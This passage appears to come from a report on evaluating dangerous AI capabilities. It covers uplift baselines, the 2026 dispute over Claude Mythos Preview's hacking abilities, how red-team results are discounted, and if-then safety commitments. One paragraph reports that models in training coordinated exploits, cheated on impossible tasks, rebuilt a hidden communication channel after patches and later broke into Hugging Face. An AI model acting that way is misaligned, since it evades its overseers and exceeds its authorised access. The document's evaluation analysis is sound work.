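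More participants won't help if the trial measures the wrong thing. If a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, a model can help people through most of it without changing the final score. Tracking intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, can reveal such progress. The average novice may also be a poor guide to a determined attacker, who could spend months learning to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, especially as people add better tools and newer models appear.

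### The argument from hands-on skill

Even if a model gives someone an excellent plan, that person may be unable to carry it out. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them or judge by eye whether they are healthy. People acquire this knowledge through practice and find it hard to put into words. On this view, a language model can supply the plan, but the main obstacle is carrying it out.

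The trials support this argument. Models greatly improved novices' answers on computer-based tasks but had little effect on how many finished the laboratory sequence. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. It also warns against comparing the sizes of the effects directly, because the studies measured such different things. OpenAI also noted in 2024 that bioterrorism was rare even though a quick search could turn up detailed instructions.

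One reply is that people overestimate how much of the skill is tacit. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of the novices without a language model managed it. Far fewer completed the whole sequence, so this shows only that one supposed barrier was low. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barriers in general. It also found that current models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure, though this doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

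Machines may also take over some of the manual work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, argues that laboratory automation and outsourcing could weaken today's physical obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get around those obstacles. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a program written by an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot. They also describe another system that grew cells about as well as people did. Somebody still had to own, install and maintain the robots. For now, this is a better reason to keep repeating the trials than to assume the physical barrier has gone.

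The most important reply is that some attackers already have the hands-on skill. Suppose an attack requires both a sound plan and successful execution, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 10% to 40% for both people below.

| Attacker | Chance of executing a sound plan | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
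| Novice | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Trained technician from another field | 60% | 6% | 24% | 18 points |

The lack of hands-on skill limits the novice to 5%, however good the plan. For the technician, planning was the main obstacle, and the model removes much of it. A reviewer who applies a discount for tacit knowledge to both of them will seriously underrate the danger from the technician. A specialist in the right field would gain less, because they could already write a sound plan. A trial of novices therefore cannot show how much the model helps other users. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth, and recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for different kinds of user.

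### When the baseline moves

By 2026, a novice's existing resources include other language models. Counting these in the baseline leads to baseline drift, where small gains hide a large cumulative one. OpenAI's fixed baseline date of 2021 and the wording of California's exclusion both guard against this.

Baseline drift is even harder to notice when trials are small. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model, and each of five successive models raises the rate by five points, until it reaches 30%. Evaluators compare each model with the one before it, using 75 people in each group. The chance of detecting each step is between about 10% and 21%, so there is almost an even chance that none of the five trials detects an increase. A trial of the same size comparing the fifth model with no model would detect the 25-point difference about 99% of the time.

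*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. If each new model is allowed to raise the expected harm by up to 20%, ten models can multiply it by about six. According to the paper, this is especially dangerous for open models because companies cannot recall them. An open release therefore raises the baseline permanently and makes the next release look safer than it otherwise would.

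Competition adds to the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies take their rivals' expected models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose a different company made each of the five models in the example above. The company with the fifth can truthfully say that withholding it would lower the success rate by only five points, because novices would use the fourth instead. Each earlier company could have said the same about its own model, but all five models together raised the rate by 25 points.

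The right baseline depends on the decision, because a baseline without AI would exaggerate what one company could prevent by withholding one model.

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to withhold one model | Marginal risk, compared with everything attackers can already use, including other models |
| Whether AI developers together have added too much danger | Marginal risk, compared with a fixed date or with no AI |
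| How much to spend on vaccines, screening and computer security | Absolute risk from all sources |
| Whether to accept a new kind of danger, such as an AI system escaping human control | Absolute risk, since there is no earlier level to subtract |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating marginal risk as the amount of added harm rather than as a percentage of the existing level. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how analysts can estimate the existing level when a trial is impossible. They start from the historical frequency of similar events and from past cases, ask specialists to review the figures, and then estimate what language models add.

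A developer deciding whether to release an open model needs more than one row of the table. Comparing the model with its rivals shows what withholding it would achieve today. Because the release is permanent, the developer must also consider what people could do with the model after further training or with better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison made on the day of release cannot settle this. A small marginal risk on that day is therefore a weaker reason to release an open model than a closed one, which the developer can still withdraw.

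## Reading a disputed result, the case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Within two days, a security company reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same software flaws, and many readers concluded that there was little to worry about. Researchers published evidence on the dispute over the next six months, so we can now check how far that conclusion was justified.

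### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's claims covered two skills, discovery (finding a flaw in software) and exploitation (turning the flaw into a working attack). An attacker needs both to use an unknown flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, compares discovery to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design and exploitation to making the lockpick.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 7, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and test the code. They started each copy of the model on a different file, beginning with the files that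 looked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

Searching for unknown flaws also answered one common reason for a discount, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

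The evidence on exploitation was more striking. The team gave two models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit a flaw overnight, and had a complete, working attack by morning. This suggests large uplift for novices, but it is an anecdote from inside Anthropic.

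Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that restricted access to the model. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to fix the flaws before other developers built similar models.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from documents it kept private. When it later releases a document, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the document existed in April. The fingerprint cannot show how serious the flaw is. Anthropic reported that security contractors it had hired reviewed 198 of the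 model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The company had a commercial interest in the claim, because it planned to sell access to the model and warning about the model's power was a good way to advertise it.

### Eight out of eight

The best-known reply was *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler one in the operating system OpenBSD. He cut out the function (a short, named part of a program) that contained each flaw and asked eight small or cheap models whether it was vulnerable. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw.

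Recognising a flaw means little if a model also reports flaws in safe code. A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the eight still called the FreeBSD function vulnerable after programmers had repaired it. Fort tested seven of the models on both versions and published the results on April 9. They flagged the flawed version in all 20 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 13 of 19. The value of a warning depends on the ratio of these rates:

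$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no flaw})} \approx \frac{20/20}{13/19} \approx 1.5$$

By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds of a flaw by this ratio. If a reviewer put the chance of a serious flaw in a function at 1%, a warning from one of these models would raise that chance to only about 1.5%. Ordinary safe code might cause fewer false alarms than repaired code, which still looks much like the flawed version. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in all six runs, but three runs on repaired code are too few to show that it is reliable.

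Fort acknowledged the limits of his test. The models saw only the relevant function, and the OpenBSD question included a hint about what to consider. He called the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The models had no tools, and nobody asked them to build and run an attack. Fort wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable, and that he disputed only how exclusive its abilities were.

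Fort concluded more broadly that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". By "moat" he meant a lasting advantage over competitors, and by "system" the scaffold and the security expertise built into it. AISLE sells such a system, so Fort had a commercial interest too. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called Mythos "marketing hype" and cited AISLE's research, apparently advises the company.

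Others turned Fort's limited result into a general dismissal. The title of The Decoder's article, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, used almost the same image as Weizenbaum had for ELIZA, although the article itself said that the replications did not dispute the model's overall performance. It also described a second replication, in which Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent.

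### Searching without being told where to look

On April 17, Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, published a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each of the two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per file, which made 80 attempts across all five models. The models named the right function as their main finding in three attempts and mentioned it at all in 21. None of them fully described either flaw.

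They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each identified the FreeBSD flaw and a way around one of the code's protections in all eight attempts. Four of the five models found at least part of the OpenBSD flaw in nearly every attempt, though they rarely found all of it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* says the models "still mostly failed" at this stage, which is harsher than Semgrep's tables support.

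The gap between the two stages shows how much Fort helped the models by choosing the function. But eight attempts are a weak test of what a cheap model could find in thousands, since even a model that rarely succeeds may then succeed at least once. The harder problem would be picking out the correct report from the others.

*System Over Model* describes a scaffold that Fort built to deal with both problems, a scanner that sends every file in a program to a cheap model. One request produces a security briefing on the file, another looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review are meant to reject false alarms. Fort reused three models from his first experiment, which allows a rough comparison on the FreeBSD flaw.

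| Test, three models with three runs each | Found the flaw in the original code | Reported it in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Single function, no scaffold | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, with the scanner | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms, so the ratio of correct to false warnings improved from 2.25 to 6. This somewhat supports Fort's claim about systems, although the numbers are small and he built the scanner after the flaw was public. The comparison also excludes any false alarms about other parts of the file.

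The better evidence comes from flaws that nobody had reported. Fort ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of possible flaws survived the automatic review. He and his colleagues used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 ranked highest and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug, and the security team began investigating a possible vulnerability about 26 years old. All of the experiments in the article cost less than $100 in total, not counting the reviewers' time.

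Cheap models can therefore find real flaws without anyone pointing to the right function, if someone can sort through the results. This seriously challenges the idea that only Mythos Preview could do such work, but it does not show that cheap models find the same flaws as Mythos Preview. Fort did not report that the scanner rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and wrote that it would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

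### Turning flaws into attacks

None of these experiments tested whether cheap models could exploit what they found. Fort had asked some of them to plan an attack using the FreeBSD flaw, and their plans were plausible, but nobody tried them. None of the models came up with the method that Mythos Preview had used to get round the main obstacle. Fort thought that this inventive step might be the real difference between the restricted model and the cheap ones.

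*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. AISI also tested complete attacks by giving the model access to a simulated corporate network and telling it to take control. The attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

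AISI then applied its own discount. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. This discount is sound because it is based on an obstacle that real attackers would face and that the test left out.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to weaken the case for restricting Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same network attack in two of ten attempts and had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of security puzzles. Ten attempts each are too few to distinguish GPT-5.5's 20% success rate from Mythos Preview's 30%. Sceptics also said that people had been using GPT-5.5 without any catastrophe.

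Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found two reasons why the models had looked similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the leading models, which both scored close to the maximum. In AISI's first report, Mythos Preview had failed to complete the second of its simulated networks. When AISI tested the April version, the model completed that network in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all of its attempts.

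Harder tests of exploitation appeared in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level in the same scaffold, though one did on two flaws in a private scaffold. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's designers verified the results.

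The lead was much smaller on another benchmark. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 known flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. Cheng and colleagues report 15 for Opus 4.6. One difference is that ExploitBench kept the standard protections against attack on, while the main ExploitGym test turned them off. Mythos Preview's advantage may therefore be greatest against software with its defences in place.

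These benchmarks also bear on the claim, often used to discount AI capabilities, that a model only repeats published attacks. Seunghyun Lee, one of the designers of ExploitBench, had once discussed a plan of attack with another researcher, and both had dismissed it as too complex. Lee wrote that Mythos Preview carried out that plan "without any publicly available information" on the technique.

These results are also evidence against a broad reading of Fort's slogan. In the Firefox experiment, both of Anthropic's models worked on the same flaws, and on ExploitBench every model had the same scaffold and budget. A better scaffold might also help, but changing the model made a very large difference to exploitation.

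Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even a three-month lead, the low end for Mythos Preview, would be a clear advance, so the claim that the whole announcement was marketing does not fit the evidence on exploitation.

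XBOW, a company that tests websites for security flaws, reached a more mixed verdict. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) reports that his firm ran Mythos Preview on web applications with known flaws. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Ziegler found it extremely strong at reading code. He found it less impressive at proving that a flaw worked on a live site, a task that XBOW sells a system for and where success may depend on how the owners have configured the site.

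Ziegler also adjusted the results for cost. On XBOW's benchmarks, a cheaper model given more time could match or beat the restricted Mythos Preview for the same money. This gives companies a good reason to choose the cheaper model, but it is less reassuring about the risk of attacks, because an attacker on a budget could choose that model too.

### The experience of curl and Firefox

Benchmarks cannot show how much Mythos Preview improved vulnerability discovery in practice, and reports from software maintainers conflict. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In a post collected with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he described a scan that someone with access to the model had run for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, which they rated low severity. They classed three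 as false positives and the remaining one as an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. His reasoning was better than the quotation suggests, because he could compare the model with other AI tools, which had already led to between 200 and 300 corrections in curl over eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools had an easier job because they went first, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software.

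He also kept the comparison between tools separate from the question of danger. In the same post, he warned that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws and that attackers will use them on any project that doesn't use them itself. Quoting only his remark about marketing makes him seem much less worried than he was.

A single run of Mythos Preview seems to have missed several flaws in curl that other people found, many of them using AI. By late May, curl's team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for its next release, a record for the project, though some of the reports may have arrived before the scan. This makes Epoch AI's explanation for the poor result less convincing. It held that curl had few flaws left because earlier models had already found what Mythos Preview could have found.

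Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had the opposite experience. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* attributes to Mythos Preview 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new class of flaw. But Carlini and colleagues mention that the older Opus 4.6 had already found 112 genuine bugs in the same browser. Without knowing how much effort went into each search, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the model.

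The same problem affects the overall statistics. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's credits had also greatly increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI therefore judged the practical gain in discovery unclear. It thought the model's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

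Two later comparisons support this caution. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* claims that his company's system matches Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, though not at writing exploits. In one set of OpenSSL fixes, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one of those five. The article is openly promotional, and these counts depend on where each company chose to look. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* covered one type of access-control flaw and ranked Mythos 15th of 17 systems by the share of flaws found. Semgrep cautioned that it had scored Mythos by a different method and that the set-up used for Mythos was also looking for many other types of flaw.

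### Whether restricting one model still helps

Fort's replication bears mainly on one of the four questions to ask before applying a discount: what people could already do without the model. They could apparently do a good deal of discovery without it. That lowers the estimate of how much danger Mythos Preview *adds*, but it raises the estimate of how much danger exists, because many more people can afford the cheap models.

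Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* concluded from its own replication that public models already had the capabilities in question, and argued that defenders should prepare for that instead of relying on a restriction. Unlike the general dismissals, this position is consistent, because someone who believes that anyone can now find serious flaws for $100 has no reason to feel safer.

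The case for restricting access also depends on exploitation. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker finds a flaw and exploits it, and that success at one step is independent of success at the other. To concede as much as possible to the sceptics, suppose also that Mythos Preview adds nothing to discovery but raises the chance of exploitation to 40%. The chances below are invented.

| What attackers can do without the model | Success without it | Success with it | Gain from withholding it |
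|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw 10% of the time, exploit it 4% of the time | 0.4% | 4% | 3.6 points |
| Find 50%, exploit 4% | 2% | 20% | 18 points |
| Find 50%, exploit 40% | 20% | 20% | None |

If cheap models make it easier to discover flaws but not to exploit them, as in the second row, withholding Mythos Preview prevents five times as many successful attacks as in the first. The replications then strengthen the case for the restriction, because attackers can find plenty of flaws and lack only the means to exploit them. If cheap models can do both, as in the third row, the restriction prevents no attacks, and attacks succeed 50 times as often as in the first row even while Anthropic withholds its model.

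For well-defended software, the evidence available in the spring of 2026 fitted the second row best. The evidence was less clear for weakly defended networks, where GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's first comparison. Restricting one company's model could not prevent attacks on such networks for long.

Restricting access also has a downside, because people who cannot use the model cannot defend themselves with it. Fort wrote his promotional article after a US government directive had suspended access for non-US nationals. He had reason to emphasize the suspension, but a European hospital does need its software repaired as much as an American one. Cheap scanners help such defenders even if they are much worse than Mythos Preview at exploitation, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it without building an attack.

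### Cheaper models and the October disclosures

The value of the restriction also depended on how soon other models would catch up. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap for models that anyone can download. The best of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June. On short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched those released about seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

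AISI warned that this did not show whether downloadable models would repeat the large advance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The next downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. If GLM-5.3 is as close to the American models as Axios reported, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead of under five months.

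Cheaper models had also become better at long tasks. In CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), Ziegler says that giving a cheap model more time had not worked six months earlier, because the model would get lost. By August it often worked well enough for the cheap model to overtake a more expensive one. By AISI's figures, one attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Those attempts would help less than the usual formula for repeated trials predicts if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

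CyberScoop also describes an experiment by Anthropic that supports Fort's emphasis on the system. Agents found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects when they worked separately and 266 when they shared information and coordinated. The coordinated team apparently used about four times as many tokens, which would explain some but probably not all of the difference.

In October, Anthropic replaced its fixed list of partners with a programme that gives qualifying security professionals one of three levels of access. Later that month, serious software flaws became public in quick succession. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and a leak that forced developers to prepare emergency fixes. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reported a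 flaw in versions of GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code, going back 12 years. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the software developer Silcock (2026) listed eight such cases from about a week and asked whether every week would now look the same.

People called the wave of disclosures "Black October", and some saw it as proof that the warnings in April had been right. Flaws had clearly become easier to find, but the wave is weaker evidence of harm. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, but doesn't by itself show that the finder used AI or that attackers did any damage. Disclosures would also rise if defenders were succeeding.

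Nathan Lambert, a prominent sceptic who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little had changed. A few weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, October 30, 2026), he largely stood by this argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still thought that others had exaggerated by speaking of "an actual disaster".

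Lambert also described a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox. He pointed out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. That is a fair reason to lower the estimate for an amateur working alone, but it is a small obstacle for criminal groups, which have been luring people to malicious websites for decades.

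His original argument had a weakness even before the October disclosures. GLM-5.3 became available after defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview and other models to repair important software. If the release did little damage, one reason may be that defenders had already fixed the most dangerous flaws. The quiet month after the release is good evidence against predictions of immediate collapse in September, but much weaker evidence about what attackers could have done with the same capability in April.

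## Reporting red-team results and acting on if-then commitments

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview took place in public, where anyone could rebut a weak reason for discounting the model's capabilities. Most red-team results pass from reader to reader inside a company, and each reader can lower the estimate of danger before somebody decides what to do.

Suppose a red team reports that novices using a model took control of nine of 20 practice hospital servers, mostly by adapting published exploits. The team estimates a 60% chance that the model would give novices dangerous help. A colleague summarises this for managers as "moderate success, mainly through known exploits". A security expert reads the summary, sees no new methods and lowers the estimate. A panel then compares the expert's opinion with the developer's threshold, and an executive who sees only the panel's verdict decides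 whether to release the model.

Suppose also that the reliance on published exploits justifies cutting the estimate by a third, to 40%. If the summary writer, the expert and the panel each make that cut without knowing that the others have, the result is

$$60\% \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 18\%$$

The executive then acts on 18% when the evidence supports 40%. Each reader made a reasonable correction, but together they counted the same fact three times, and no one can tell this from the final figure.

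A warning can also lead to too weak a response, even if everyone accepts the result. CSIS cites a timeline of events before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, patched the flaws involved and resumed training. But the models could still find another way to communicate, and within days they had rebuilt their channel, which they later used during the break-in.

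### How striking out one success changes the verdict

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a formal model of how testing tracks danger. They place tests on a scale of severity, y, and write M(y) = 1 when a test shows that a system has reached level y. The estimate of danger is the highest level that any test reveals:

$$\hat{y} = \sup\{\,y : M(y) = 1\,\}$$

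Suppose a developer's threshold is level 6 and a system passes tests at levels 2, 3, 4 and 7. The estimate is the highest level passed, 7, so the system has crossed the threshold. If a reviewer discounts the success at level 7 because the system used a search engine, the estimate falls to 4. Discounting the other three successes instead would leave the estimate at 7. Someone who wants to release the system therefore needs only one plausible objection, to the most alarming result.

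The model also gives the chance that testing misses a crossing altogether. Let r(u) be the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, y* the threshold and y_t the system's true level. Then

$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

In one illustration, Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 on a ten-point scale. With a detection rate of 0.5 per level, there is about an 8% chance that the crossing is still undetected when the true danger reaches 10. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built tests for the more severe dangers, that chance rises to about 40%.

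Mistaken discounts have a similar effect. If reviewers wrongly strike out each genuine success independently with probability d, the detection rate falls from r to (1 − d)r. With d = 0.5, the chance of a miss rises from 8% to 29%. But an objection such as "it used standard tools" usually applies to many successes at once. If reviewers have an even chance of accepting such an objection and striking out every success above the threshold, the chance of a miss is about 54%.

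Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to effective testing. Staff who face a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, perhaps by designing new tests to support it. Bova and colleagues present this as a possible failure and do not measure how often it happens.

For simplicity, their model leaves out false positives, so its estimate can be too low but never too high. Real tests produce false positives, and taking the highest result increases their effect. If 20 tests lie above a system's true level and each has a 2% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A rule against discarding any success would therefore cause many false alarms.

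Repeating the test on a new task is a better way to find out whether the capability is real. Suppose a system with the capability passes the new task 80% of the time and one without it passes 2% of the time. A second success would then multiply the odds that the capability is real by 40, and a failure would divide them by about five.

### Who has to prove what

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is a detailed introduction to if-then commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies along these lines. In the version Karnofsky describes, a developer also promises to delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. People who disagree about whether dangerous models are coming soon can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the developer if the capability never appears. Karnofsky disclosed that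 he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model can do this must make sure that determined users cannot get such advice from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal its weights.

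A promise to act if a model has some capability leaves open what the developer should do when nobody is sure the model has it. The developer could wait until evaluators have shown the capability, or act unless they have ruled it out. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra. Under the first, a reviewer can prevent action just by raising doubt about a single success.

Ruling out a capability is probably impossible. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound, even when the system fails. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

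Karnofsky accepts this limit and proposes using tests that are easier than the harmful task. A model that fails even these is probably well short of the dangerous capability. A developer can also leave a buffer by adding safeguards when the results suggest the capability is near.

An easy biology quiz is meant to clear models that are too weak to pass it. Reviewers often discount a pass because the model recalled textbook facts, which is a long way from making a weapon. That is true, but they still need other evidence that the model is safe. Karnofsky also recognises the opposite error, in which memorisation makes a model look more capable than it is.

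### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to apply such a rule in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. The company was deciding whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree.

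Anthropic distinguished "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it has crossed one. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The company calculated an uplift of 2.53 times. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk.

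The result was therefore on the acceptable side of the line, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Both were good reasons to discount the danger, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible with such small groups, because if the true averages were 65% and 23%, each only two points from the measured one, the ratio would have been above 2.8.

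Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for ruling the capability in, but it scored only 0.72 on another. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. They wrote a detailed report and had no fixed pass mark, so the verdict depended on how readers weighed those two findings.

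Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 while stating that it did not know whether the model needed it, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. If the policy had required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same evidence would have supported releasing Opus 4 under the older safeguards.

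Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from any model they had tested. The company had also decided after its previous release to prepare the safeguards early, to have them ready and to start improving them. This made caution much easier, because Anthropic did not have to delay the release for months while engineers built the safeguards.

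A company can rewrite its own if-then commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Its May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, even though the company said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed that level. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

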